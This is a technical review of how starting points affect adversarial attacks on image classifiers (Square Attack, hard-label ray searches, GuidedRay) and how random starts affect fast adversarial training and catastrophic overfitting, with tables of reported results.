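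The AttackBench comparison by Cinà and colleagues does not favour either clean or random starts. An attack scores 100% if it always matches the smallest perturbation found by any attack tested. On CIFAR-10 under L_2, DDN and APGD tied for first with 92.9%, although DDN starts at the clean image and APGD at a random point. Cinà and colleagues attribute the success of the leading attacks mainly to normalised gradients and step sizes that adapt during the run, and do not list the starting point as a factor.

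They found that extra random starts can be harmful when computation is limited. To use APGD as a minimum-norm attack, they ran it at different thresholds, doubling or halving the threshold until they had bracketed the smallest successful one, then narrowing the interval. They allowed a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Under L_1, the original APGD scored about 91% with one random start per threshold, while the version in ART, another attack library, scored about 26% with five.

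A budget of 1,000 steps is enough to test ten thresholds with one 100-step start each, but only two thresholds with five such starts each. The L_1 search begins at a threshold of 10, so if the attack succeeds there and at 5, using five starts per threshold exhausts the budget before any smaller threshold can be tested. For this kind of search, it is better to find the approximate threshold with one start and add more starts only near the end.

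## Starting points when gradients are unavailable

A poor starting point slows an attack more when the attack can only query the model. One backward pass on a CIFAR-10 image gives PGD 3,072 partial derivatives, which is often enough to leave a bad start within a few steps. A score-based attack gets ten numbers per query and would need about 3,072 further queries to estimate the same gradient one pixel value at a time. A label-only attack gets even less information, because queries close to the clean image return the same correct label in every direction. Evaluators also cap the number of queries, often at 5,000 or 10,000, so escaping a poor start leaves fewer queries for the rest of the search.

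### Square Attack's starting patterns

Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, uses the model's output scores. At each step, it tries a change to a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if it raises the margin loss. The squares shrink as the attack runs.

Under L_infinity, the attack starts from vertical stripes one pixel wide. It draws a random sign for each column and colour channel, then shifts every value in that column and channel by ε with that sign. A 224 × 224 colour image therefore needs 672 random signs for its 150,528 values. Before clipping, the starting point is always a corner of the ball.

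Under L_2, the attack divides the image into a 5 × 5 grid of tiles. Each tile contains two neighbouring bumps of opposite sign, which fade towards the edges without reaching zero. The attack scales the whole pattern to length ε and clips it to the image box. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 0.5 and tiles six pixels wide, the peaks are about eight grey levels high, compared with 2.3 for a typical value in a Gaussian start. If clipping shortens the perturbation, later updates can use the remaining length.

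*Square Attack* compares several initialisations on a standard ResNet-50 using 1,000 ImageNet images, with perturbations limited to 0.05 in L_infinity norm and 5 in L_2 norm. With every initialisation, the attack fooled the model on more than 99% of the images.

| Norm | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_infinity | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |
| L_infinity | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
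| L_infinity | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
| L_infinity | Uniform noise | 91 | 26 |
| L_2 | 5 × 5 tiling | 616 | 170 |
| L_2 | Vertical stripes | 655 | 186 |
| L_2 | Random signs | 660 | 187 |
| L_2 | Gaussian noise | 696 | 189 |

The L_infinity differences are larger than chance would explain, since the mean for vertical stripes varied by only about 2 queries between random seeds. Stripes mainly help on easy images. When the attack changed scattered pixels instead of squares, starting from stripes lowered the median from 132 queries to 48 but raised the mean slightly, from 393 to 401. On a VGG-16 network, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images.

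The L_2 ranking is less certain. Over ten seeds, the tiled start averaged 638 queries with a standard deviation of 12, so the 616 in the table came from a fairly lucky run. Most of the tiled start's lead over stripes and random signs could be due to chance.

Croce and Hein adapted the L_2 version to L_1 by measuring all lengths in the L_1 norm. Scaling alone would give a weak L_1 start, because a tiled pattern of norm 12 would change a CIFAR-10 image by only about five grey levels at its peaks. Clipping perturbations from the surface of the ball, as the L_2 attack does, also worked poorly. Their attack instead uses the tripled changes and exact projection, which make the perturbation sparser. With 5,000 queries at ε = 12, it lowered the robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' L_2-trained model to 50.3%, compared with 70.5% for the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. These figures are for whole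 attacks, so they do not isolate the effect of the start.

Working without gradients can also make the starting point matter less. On the logit-squeezed digit model, PGD with 10,000 starts reduced robust accuracy to 5.0%, while a single run of Square Attack with at most 20,000 queries reduced it to 2.6%. On the CIFAR-10 version, however, PGD with 100 starts was stronger, reducing robust accuracy to 1.7%, compared with 7.2% for Square Attack.

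### Why structured patterns beat pixel noise

The first layer of a convolutional network computes weighted sums over small windows of the image. Independent noise partly cancels out in each sum, but changes that follow a pattern can add up.

A 3 × 3 filter that detects vertical edges can have columns (−1, −2, −1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 1). Changing each pixel by ±ε alters its output by at most 8ε. Vertical stripes reach this maximum whenever the stripes over the two outer columns have opposite signs, which happens half the time, and the effect repeats down the image. Independent random signs reach it in only one window out of 32. Vertical stripes have no effect on the corresponding filter for horizontal edges, because each of its columns sums to zero. Their advantage therefore depends on which filters the network has learned.

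*Square Attack* makes a related argument for its square updates. A filter's output can change by the maximum amount only if every pixel in its window changes. A 6 × 6 square completely covers 16 windows of size 3 × 3, a 3 × 12 strip with the same number of pixels covers 10, and scattered pixels rarely cover any. In the L_infinity experiments, the attack needed 339 queries on average with scattered pixels, 93 with rectangles and 73 with squares.

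The paper's second explanation is that neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. If the gradient were constant over a 50 × 50 square, about the size of the first updates on ImageNet, changing every pixel with the same sign would alter the linearised loss about 50 times as much as random signs typically would. But *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* found that the largest 2% of gradient entries in convolutional networks change sign at almost every pixel, so smooth gradients can only be part of the explanation.

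### Why label-only attacks need an error to start from

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides label-only attacks into boundary search and ray search. The Boundary Attack of 2018 is an early example of boundary search. Like the gradient-based boundary attack, it starts at a misclassified image and moves towards the clean one, but it takes small random steps and keeps only those that leave the image misclassified.

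Ray search instead looks for the direction in which the clean image has to move the shortest distance before its predicted label changes. If a direction never leads to an error, its distance is infinite, and the search has no finite value to reduce.

Suppose the best direction so far leads to an error at a distance of 0.30. The attack can test a new direction with one query at that distance. If the label is still correct, the attack discards the direction. If the label is wrong, the new direction is at least as good, and the attack can locate the boundary to within 0.001 by halving the interval with each of nine more queries. Starting with a better direction avoids many of these rounds.

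Attacks without gradients traditionally use random noise or images of other classes to find a first misclassified input. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the average L_2 distance to the decision boundary was 49.4 along a Gaussian direction and 55.2 along the line to an image of another class. Despite the longer average distance, the image can still be a better place to start the search.

### Patches copied from other images

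The start matters most in a targeted attack, which must make the model predict one particular class. A photograph of that class has the right label but is usually far from the clean image. Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019), in *Copy and Paste*, used only the parts of the photograph that matter most for its label:

1. Use a second model to locate these parts in several photographs of the target class, and smooth the selection into patches.
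2. Paste patches onto the clean image at random sizes and positions to make 50 candidates.
3. Query the candidates in order of their L_2 distance from the clean image, and start from the first one with the target label.

The third step usually took fewer than ten queries. Diehl and colleagues then ran an improved version of the Boundary Attack on an Inception v3 network, with 1,000 ImageNet images and an L_2 threshold of 25.89. Starting from the closest photograph of the target class took a median of 5,485 queries, and starting from copied patches took 1,541, or 72% fewer. Retuning the attack for the patched starts lowered the median to 1,028, which gives the total reduction of 81% that the paper reports. A patched image is closer to the clean image and also differs from it in fewer pixels, so the attack can search only those pixels.

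Some patched images were already within the threshold before the attack began. Diehl and colleagues argue that an image visibly showing both a car and a dog should not count as an adversarial example. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from a threshold that allows visible patches.

An untargeted attack can start from an image of any wrong class, so it has many possible starting images. *LSDAT* (Esmaeili, Edraki and colleagues, 2021) tries them one at a time, with a fixed number of queries for each. With ten queries per starting image, success on the third query of the fourth image would take 33 queries in total. The attack also keeps a record of which starting images worked before and tries those first, beginning with the ones that worked on the same class. This saves queries, but the average query count then depends on how many images the attack has already processed, so it is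 not directly comparable with the average for an attack that treats each image separately.

### Signs drawn from the image's frequencies

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) constructs a starting direction from the clean image without querying the model. It divides the image into small blocks and uses the discrete cosine transform, as JPEG compression does, to measure how much each frequency varies between blocks. It then draws Gaussian noise with the same variation at each frequency, converts the noise back to pixels and keeps only the signs. The result is a patchy pattern in which neighbouring pixels often have the same sign.

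The paper's rationale is that models are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in the clean image. For the brightness channel, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 on a vision transformer and 0.70 on an adversarially trained network, but only 0.03 on an ordinary ResNet-50. The method still produced the closest starting points on that network, so the patchiness of the pattern may matter more than an exact match between frequencies.

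The paper also introduces a new search that flips whole runs of equal signs. An older search flips blocks of equal length, which can cut across the pattern. The table gives the average L_infinity distance to the boundary on the ordinary ResNet-50, and success rates after 500 queries on two other ImageNet models:

| Start | Distance | Transformer, older search | Transformer, new search | Adversarially trained, older search | Adversarially trained, new search |
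|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 52.5% | 70.5% | 16.5% | 42.0% |
| Uniform noise | 0.315 | 62.5% | 72.0% | 18.0% | 43.5% |
| Image of another class | 0.362 | 76.5% | 76.0% | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| All values brighter | 0.354 or 0.518 | 75.5% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Frequency-based signs | 0.078 | 75.5% | 85.5% | 28.5% | 47.0% |

The fourth start raises every value by the same amount. The paper gives two distances for it, one for each of two attacks that use it, RayS and ADBA.

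A close start did not by itself produce a better result. With the older search, frequency-based signs did no better than uniform brightening on the transformer and much worse on the adversarially trained model. They gained ten points on the transformer only with the new search, which preserves their pattern. Their two-point lead with that search on the adversarially trained model is a difference of four of the 200 test images, too few to be conclusive.

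### Starts from a substitute model

If the evaluator has another model for the same task, that model's gradients can supply a starting direction. Ma and colleagues run PGD on this substitute and use the resulting perturbation to start an untargeted ray search on the model under test. Their usual random start is the best of 100 random directions.

They tested both starts with two attacks, Prior-Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT, which also use the substitute's gradients during the search. The substitute was Inception-ResNet v2 for the Inception v4 model and ResNet-50 for the vision transformer. The table gives the average L_2 size of the perturbations on ImageNet:

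| Model and attack | Random start, 2,000 queries | PGD start, 2,000 queries | Random start, 10,000 queries | PGD start, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, Prior-Sign-OPT | 42.4 | 15.3 | 5.84 | 4.86 |
| Inception v4, Prior-OPT | 18.1 | 12.2 | 4.03 | 4.55 |
| Transformer, Prior-Sign-OPT | 28.0 | 18.4 | 4.85 | 4.33 |
| Transformer, Prior-OPT | 22.7 | 17.8 | 5.20 | 5.01 |

After 2,000 queries, the PGD start had reduced the perturbation by 22% to 64%. After 10,000 queries, the benefit was at most 17%, and in one case the random start was better. A close start can lead to a part of the boundary that contains no very small perturbation, so an evaluator with a large query budget has reason to try a random start as well.

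### Directions from varied reference images

In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) study targeted ray search under L_infinity. They derive each direction from a photograph of the target class, raising pixel values that are higher in the photograph than in the clean image and lowering those that are lower. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions led to the target class at some distance, compared with 0.5% of directions from photographs of other classes.

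Their attack then varies the photograph by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours, and tests each new direction with one query. Variety matters because similar directions tend to fail together. Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions on CIFAR-10. Sets of very similar directions contained at least one success in 73% of trials, compared with 98% for the most varied sets. The chance of success for a single direction was about 40% in both kinds of set, and 200 independent directions with that chance would almost never all fail. Output-diversified starts address the same problem in gradient attacks.

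The paper reports that the one-query test accepted 47.2% of directions on ImageNet. This is hard to reconcile with its scan of 200 distances, which found that only 10.1% of directions led to the target class. The scan clipped its images to the valid range, but the test's formula includes no clipping, so the test may accept some directions because of points outside that range.

RayS starts its search by brightening every value equally. GuidedRay starts from a different direction but then uses the same search, so the difference in their results measures the effect of the start. With 5,000 queries, GuidedRay's targeted success rate was 81.0% on CIFAR-10 and 40.2% on ImageNet, compared with 38.9% and zero for RayS. In a separate CIFAR-100 test, giving RayS one direction from a target-class photograph helped only modestly, so most of the gain there came from trying varied directions. Using 30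 reference photographs instead of one raised GuidedRay's ImageNet success rate to 77.4%.

### Results at equal query budgets

The studies use different models, norms and goals, so their success rates are comparable only within each row of this table:

| New start and comparison | Test | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied patches against closest photograph | ImageNet, targeted, L_2 | 29% against 4% at 500 | 90% against 80% at 15,000 |
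| Frequency-based attack against ADBA | ImageNet, untargeted, L_infinity | 55.0% against 22.5% at 50 | 97.5% against 93.5% at 1,000 |
| GuidedRay against best older attack | CIFAR-10, targeted, L_infinity | 14.4% against 5.2% at 500 | 81.0% against 69.5% at 5,000 |
| GuidedRay against best older attack | ImageNet, targeted, L_infinity | 17.1% against 15.0% at 500 | 40.2% against 35.5% at 5,000 |
| GuidedRay against RayS | CIFAR-10, untargeted, L_infinity | 16.9% against 10.7% at 500 | 56.6% against 54.1% at 5,000 |
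| GuidedRay against RayS | ImageNet, untargeted, L_infinity | 46.7% against 47.9% at 500 | 93.9% against 93.4% at 5,000 |

Only the starting point changes in the first row and the last two. Copied patches still had a ten-point lead after 15,000 queries. In the untargeted tests, the better starting point had little effect after 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10 and no clear effect on ImageNet at either query budget. This fits the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks, since an untargeted attack can use almost any direction that leads to an error.

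The gains are smaller in absolute terms on adversarially trained models. After 5,000 queries on such a CIFAR-10 model, GuidedRay's targeted success rate was 5.7%, compared with 1.3% for the best older attack. Its lead was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 11.5 on the ordinary model, but it still succeeded more than four times as often as the older attack. Yuan and colleagues found the same rates on a model trained with TRADES. They did not include RayS in these tests, so it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the starting point.

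After 1,000 queries against adversarially trained models, the frequency-based attack beat the best older attack by a small margin. The margin was 3.5 points on ImageNet and 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 when the attack chose its block size automatically, and 5.5 and 2 points when it used the block size that had worked best on average. The automatic version gives the more realistic estimate because an evaluator testing a new model would not know that block size in advance.

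## Random starts in adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks every image in every epoch (a full pass through the training data), so even a short attack adds a lot of computation. With seven-step PGD, an epoch takes about eight forward and backward passes per image, seven for the attack and one to update the model's weights. Fast adversarial training uses only one gradient step for the attack, which reduces the total to two.

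A single-step attack has no later steps to correct a poor start. The starting point determines where it takes its only gradient, and much of the initial noise remains in the perturbation that the model trains on. With a zero start, the attack always takes its gradient at the clean image, so training can make that gradient misleading instead of making the model robust.

### Catastrophic overfitting

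Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, the model suddenly loses almost all its accuracy under multi-step PGD but still resists the single-step attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a typical case on CIFAR-10 at a threshold of 8/255. Around epoch 23 of FGSM training, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

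Robust accuracy can collapse in much less than an epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the model every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to zero. A weak test can miss the collapse. Under three-step PGD, measured robust accuracy rose to 86%.

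### Three single-step attacks

Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss at an image z, and η for the random noise. Leaving the image box aside, the main single-step schemes are:

```
FGSM, zero start      δ = ε · sign(g(x))
FGSM, uniform start   δ = clip(η + α · sign(g(x + η)))
                          η_i uniform between −ε and ε;  α = 1.25ε
N-FGSM                δ = η + α · sign(g(x + η))
                          η_i uniform between −k and k;  k = 2ε, α = ε
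```

The clip function limits each value of the perturbation to the range from −ε to ε.

Wong and colleagues introduced the uniform start as a replacement for R+FGSM's random signs. They trained CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and tested them with PGD, using 50 steps and ten random starts:

| Training attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| FGSM, uniform start | 8/255 | 44.01% |
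| FGSM, uniform start | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| FGSM, uniform start | 16/255 | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | not stated | 50.69% |

Training took about 12 minutes with the uniform start and 69 with PGD. Stopping the zero-start run before it collapsed saved a model with 38.86% robust accuracy, so the random start did more than prevent the collapse. Wong and colleagues also computed the exact robustness of small networks on handwritten digits at a threshold of 0.1. The networks were robust on 96.8% of images after training with uniform-start FGSM and 96.7% after training with PGD. Because these figures are exact, they cannot be the result of a weak test.

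Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the uniform start raised the largest perturbation bound at which training worked on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was still zero at 10/255. Robust accuracy also collapses with longer training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

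de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, proposed N-FGSM, which treats the noise as data augmentation instead of as part of the attack. The noise can therefore exceed the threshold, and the method does not clip the result back to the ball. With the default settings, a pixel value can change by as much as 3ε.

They compared N-FGSM with GradAlign, a method by Andriushchenko and Flammarion that adds a penalty when the gradients at the clean image and at a random nearby point disagree. GradAlign costs about three times as much. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with the same threshold for training and testing:

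| Threshold | FGSM, zero start | GradAlign | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 66.0% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| 6/255 | 54.0% | 54.0% | 53.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 44.1% | 44.4% |
| 12/255 | 0.0% | 28.7% | 30.5% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 18.4% | 19.0% |

At perturbation sizes below 6/255, the zero start did as well as the others. On ImageNet at 2/255, it reached 38.2% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 36.9% for the uniform start. At 6/255, its accuracy fell to 0.1%, while the uniform start reached 16.5% and N-FGSM 17.1%. Noise is therefore useful mainly at perturbation sizes where FGSM would otherwise collapse.

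N-FGSM's default settings do not always work. De Jorge and colleagues had to increase the noise to 3ε on SVHN street-number photographs at ε = 12/255, and to 4ε for a wider network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255.

### Better coverage or smaller perturbations

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because it covers more of the ball. FGSM from the clean image changes every pixel value by exactly ε, so the model never trains on perturbations inside the ball. A uniform start adds such perturbations, but with a step of 2ε every value ends at the edge of the ball again, and the model collapses.

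Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with ten-step PGD but moving every value of each finished perturbation to −ε or ε, which puts the perturbation at a corner of the L∞ ball. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training therefore doesn't need perturbations from the interior of the ball, at least when the corner is found with a ten-step attack.

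They argued instead that the random start makes the average perturbation smaller. Consider one pixel value with a positive gradient, a uniform start and a step of 1.25ε. If the noise is above −0.25ε, which happens 62.5% of the time, the step reaches or passes ε and clipping leaves the change at ε. Otherwise the change is uniform between 0.25ε and ε, with a mean square of 0.4375ε². Overall, the mean square is

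0.625 · ε² + 0.375 · 0.4375ε² ≈ 0.789ε².

The root-mean-square change is the square root of this, 0.89ε, or about 7.1/255 at a threshold of 8/255. FGSM from the clean image always changes the value by the full 8/255. For any step α up to 2ε, the mean square is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε).

The perturbation's length matters because FGSM uses a linear approximation of the loss. To second order, the error in that approximation grows with the square of the length, so here it would be about 21% smaller.

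If this is the whole explanation, FGSM from the clean image with a step of 7/255 should work as well as the random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it did. With early stopping, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.35% for the shorter step and 45.60% for the random start, compared with 36.35% for the full step. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also reports that zero-start training with a step of 4/255 does not collapse. However, a shorter step trains the model only on a smaller ball, which makes it less robust to larger perturbations.

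N-FGSM is a counterexample to the size explanation. If the gradient's sign does not depend on the noise, the mean square change is (2ε)²/3 + ε², and its root is 1.53ε. The same calculation for other CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255 gives:

| Noise range | Step | Clipped to the ball | Root-mean-square change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ε | no effect | 1.00ε | 0% |
| ±ε | ε | yes | 0.82ε | 44.0% |
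| ±ε | 1.25ε | yes | 0.89ε | 46.1% |
| ±ε | 2ε | yes | 1.00ε | 0% |
| ±ε | 1.25ε | no | 1.38ε | 49.7% |
| ±2ε | ε | no | 1.53ε | 48.1% |
| ±ε | 1.5ε | no | 1.61ε | 0% |

The first four rows fit the size explanation, but the next two do not, because their perturbations are larger than FGSM's, yet the models stay robust. Measuring the change from the noisy image, where the attack takes its gradient, does not resolve this, because that distance is ε per value for both N-FGSM and zero-start FGSM, and only FGSM collapses.

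De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss surface during training, as GradAlign does through its penalty. Their plots of the loss surface after training support this, showing distortion for FGSM with a zero or uniform start but not for N-FGSM or GradAlign. A smooth surface could also result from avoiding the collapse, so the plots do not establish the cause.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) also suggests that random starts help a model recover once overfitting begins. Its experiment used FGSM without random starts but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the model's robustness began to collapse. The model lost and regained its robustness several times and ended up robust, while training with random starts alone failed after about 15,000 batches.

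These experiments show that random starts are one of several ways to prevent the collapse. A smaller step is enough at moderate thresholds, and strong noise can work even though it makes the perturbations larger. Neither the coverage explanation nor the size explanation accounts for all the results.

### Starts from earlier batches and epochs

An attack can also start from an old perturbation. "Free" adversarial training (2019) processes each batch several times in a row. Each backward pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation, and the next pass continues from the updated perturbation. The method does not reset the perturbation between batches, so the first pass on each new image starts from a perturbation made for a different image.

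Wong and colleagues tried the same kind of start with ordinary FGSM training and reached 42.37% robust accuracy, close to the 44.01% from uniform noise. They concluded that the start mainly needs to be nonzero.

This result also counts against Wong and colleagues' coverage explanation. If the step is ε and the first perturbation is zero, every later perturbation changes each pixel value by −ε, 0 or ε, apart from the effect of the image box. They attribute R+FGSM's failure in training to this same restriction. The size explanation fits better. If the new gradient's sign is independent of the old perturbation, two thirds of the changes are ±ε in the long run and one third are zero, so the root-mean-square change is 0.82ε, the same as for a uniform start with that step.

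Keeping the perturbation from the previous batch takes only about 1.6 MB of memory for 128 CIFAR-10 images. Storing a separate starting point for each training image from earlier epochs takes far more. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* introduced such starts under the name FGSM-PGI. The paper's rationale is that two-step PGD amounts to FGSM from an adversarial starting point, so a perturbation from earlier in training can provide a similar start without the extra gradient. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes one version, FGSM-MEP, which uses information from previous epochs.

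Storing one perturbation per training image at four bytes per value takes about 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10, 4.9 GB for Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels) and about 770 GB for the full ImageNet training set at 224 × 224. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) measured that FGSM-PGI needed 1.15 GB more memory than a uniform start on CIFAR-10 and 14 GB more on Tiny-ImageNet, so their program probably stores more than one value per colour channel of each pixel.

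Their benchmark trained all methods with the same networks and schedules, three times each. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the standard deviation between runs, and peak memory:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Memory, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 4.56 GB |
| FGSM, uniform start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 4.56 GB |
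| "Free" training | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 13.51 ± 0.12% | 4.57 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 4.56 GB |
| FGSM-UAP | 49.44 ± 0.14% | 18.90 ± 0.28% | 4.58 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 18.57 GB |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 4.56 GB |

For each model, Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy against PGD on separate validation images. The zero start therefore scores 37% instead of 0%, and the table shows the robustness each method reached, not whether it later collapsed.

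FGSM-PGI came within 0.6 points of PGD on CIFAR-10 in 38% of the training time. It also adds a penalty to the training loss, so the gain does not come from the start alone. FGSM-UAP starts from universal perturbations, patterns that work on many images. It avoids nearly all of FGSM-PGI's extra memory use, and its robust accuracy is less than a point lower.

Wu and colleagues give each image several new starting points at a time, using their sampling scheme, which spreads the points evenly. All images in a batch share the same starts to save computation. Combined with N-FGSM, their framework raised robust accuracy on photographs of street numbers by more than 13% at 8/255. But it also selects which of the resulting adversarial examples to train on, so the gain can't be attributed to the starts alone.

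### Whether random starts are still necessary

Random starts remain common in 2026, but they do not reliably prevent training from collapsing. Pan's single-step method starts each batch from a new perturbation of random signs with size ε/2, then takes a gradient step of size ε and clips the result. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. On average, half of the values in the final perturbation have magnitude ε and half have magnitude ε/2, so the root-mean-square magnitude is 0.79ε. This is smaller than with Wong and colleagues' uniform start, but it did not prevent the collapses. The comparison is not exact, because Pan trained for 100 epochs and added other terms to the loss.

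Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the model's weights that barely changes the training loss. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy. Pan therefore leaves the random start unchanged and resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than eight points.

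With this reset, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. Four runs are too few to rule out further failures, and Pan notes that the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%. The reset fails with zero-start FGSM because the running average eventually loses its robustness too.

Training with many steps depends less on random starts. Wong and colleagues describe PGD training as a method that can start from either zero or a random point. However, de Jorge and colleagues found that two-step PGD training still collapses at larger thresholds.

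### Training under L_2 and L_1 thresholds

De Jorge and colleagues saw single-step training collapse under L_2 and L_1 as well, and N-FGSM prevented this under both norms. Most of the collapses occurred at thresholds far above the usual ones. To match thresholds across norms, De Jorge and colleagues used the length, in each norm, of a perturbation that changes every value equally. By this measure, the usual CIFAR-10 thresholds of 0.5 for L_2 and 12 for L_1 correspond to L_infinity thresholds of only about 2.3/255 and 1/255. Zero-start FGSM training works at L_infinity thresholds this small, so a random start may be unnecessary for single-step training at the usual L_2 and L_1 thresholds.

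Croce and Hein found in 2021 that adversarial training under L_1 collapsed even with a multi-step attack. They trained a CIFAR-10 model at ε = 12 with ten-step SLIDE. After about 4,000 training iterations, the model still resisted SLIDE, but its accuracy under a 100-step APGD attack fell to nearly zero. Maini and colleagues had earlier reported less than 8% robust accuracy after training with their own L_1 PGD.

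Training with ten steps of L_1-APGD did not collapse. The resulting model had 60.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and 59.7% when Croce and Hein counted an attack on an input as successful if any of five other attacks succeeded. The next best model in their comparison had about 52% under both tests.

They tentatively suggest that SLIDE's perturbations all have a similar sparsity, so the model learns to resist perturbations of that sparsity and little else. APGD's steps vary in sparsity, both during a run and between images. This explanation resembles the coverage explanation for L_infinity, except that the variety is in sparsity rather than in points inside the ball.

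Croce and Hein's own results show that a fixed sparsity is not enough to cause the collapse. When SLIDE updated 5% of the values at each step instead of 1%, training no longer collapsed, so the number of values matters too. Robust accuracy was only about 50%, which they attribute to the weaker attack. Tramèr and Boneh had also seen overfitting with a fixed sparsity, and dealt with it by drawing the sparsity at random and using 20 steps.

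A random start is unlikely to solve this problem for SLIDE. The Laplace noise fades within a few steps, so it can do little to vary the sparsity of the final perturbation. The effect of APGD's sparse start lasts longer and might add some variety, but Croce and Hein did not train models that differed only in the starting point.
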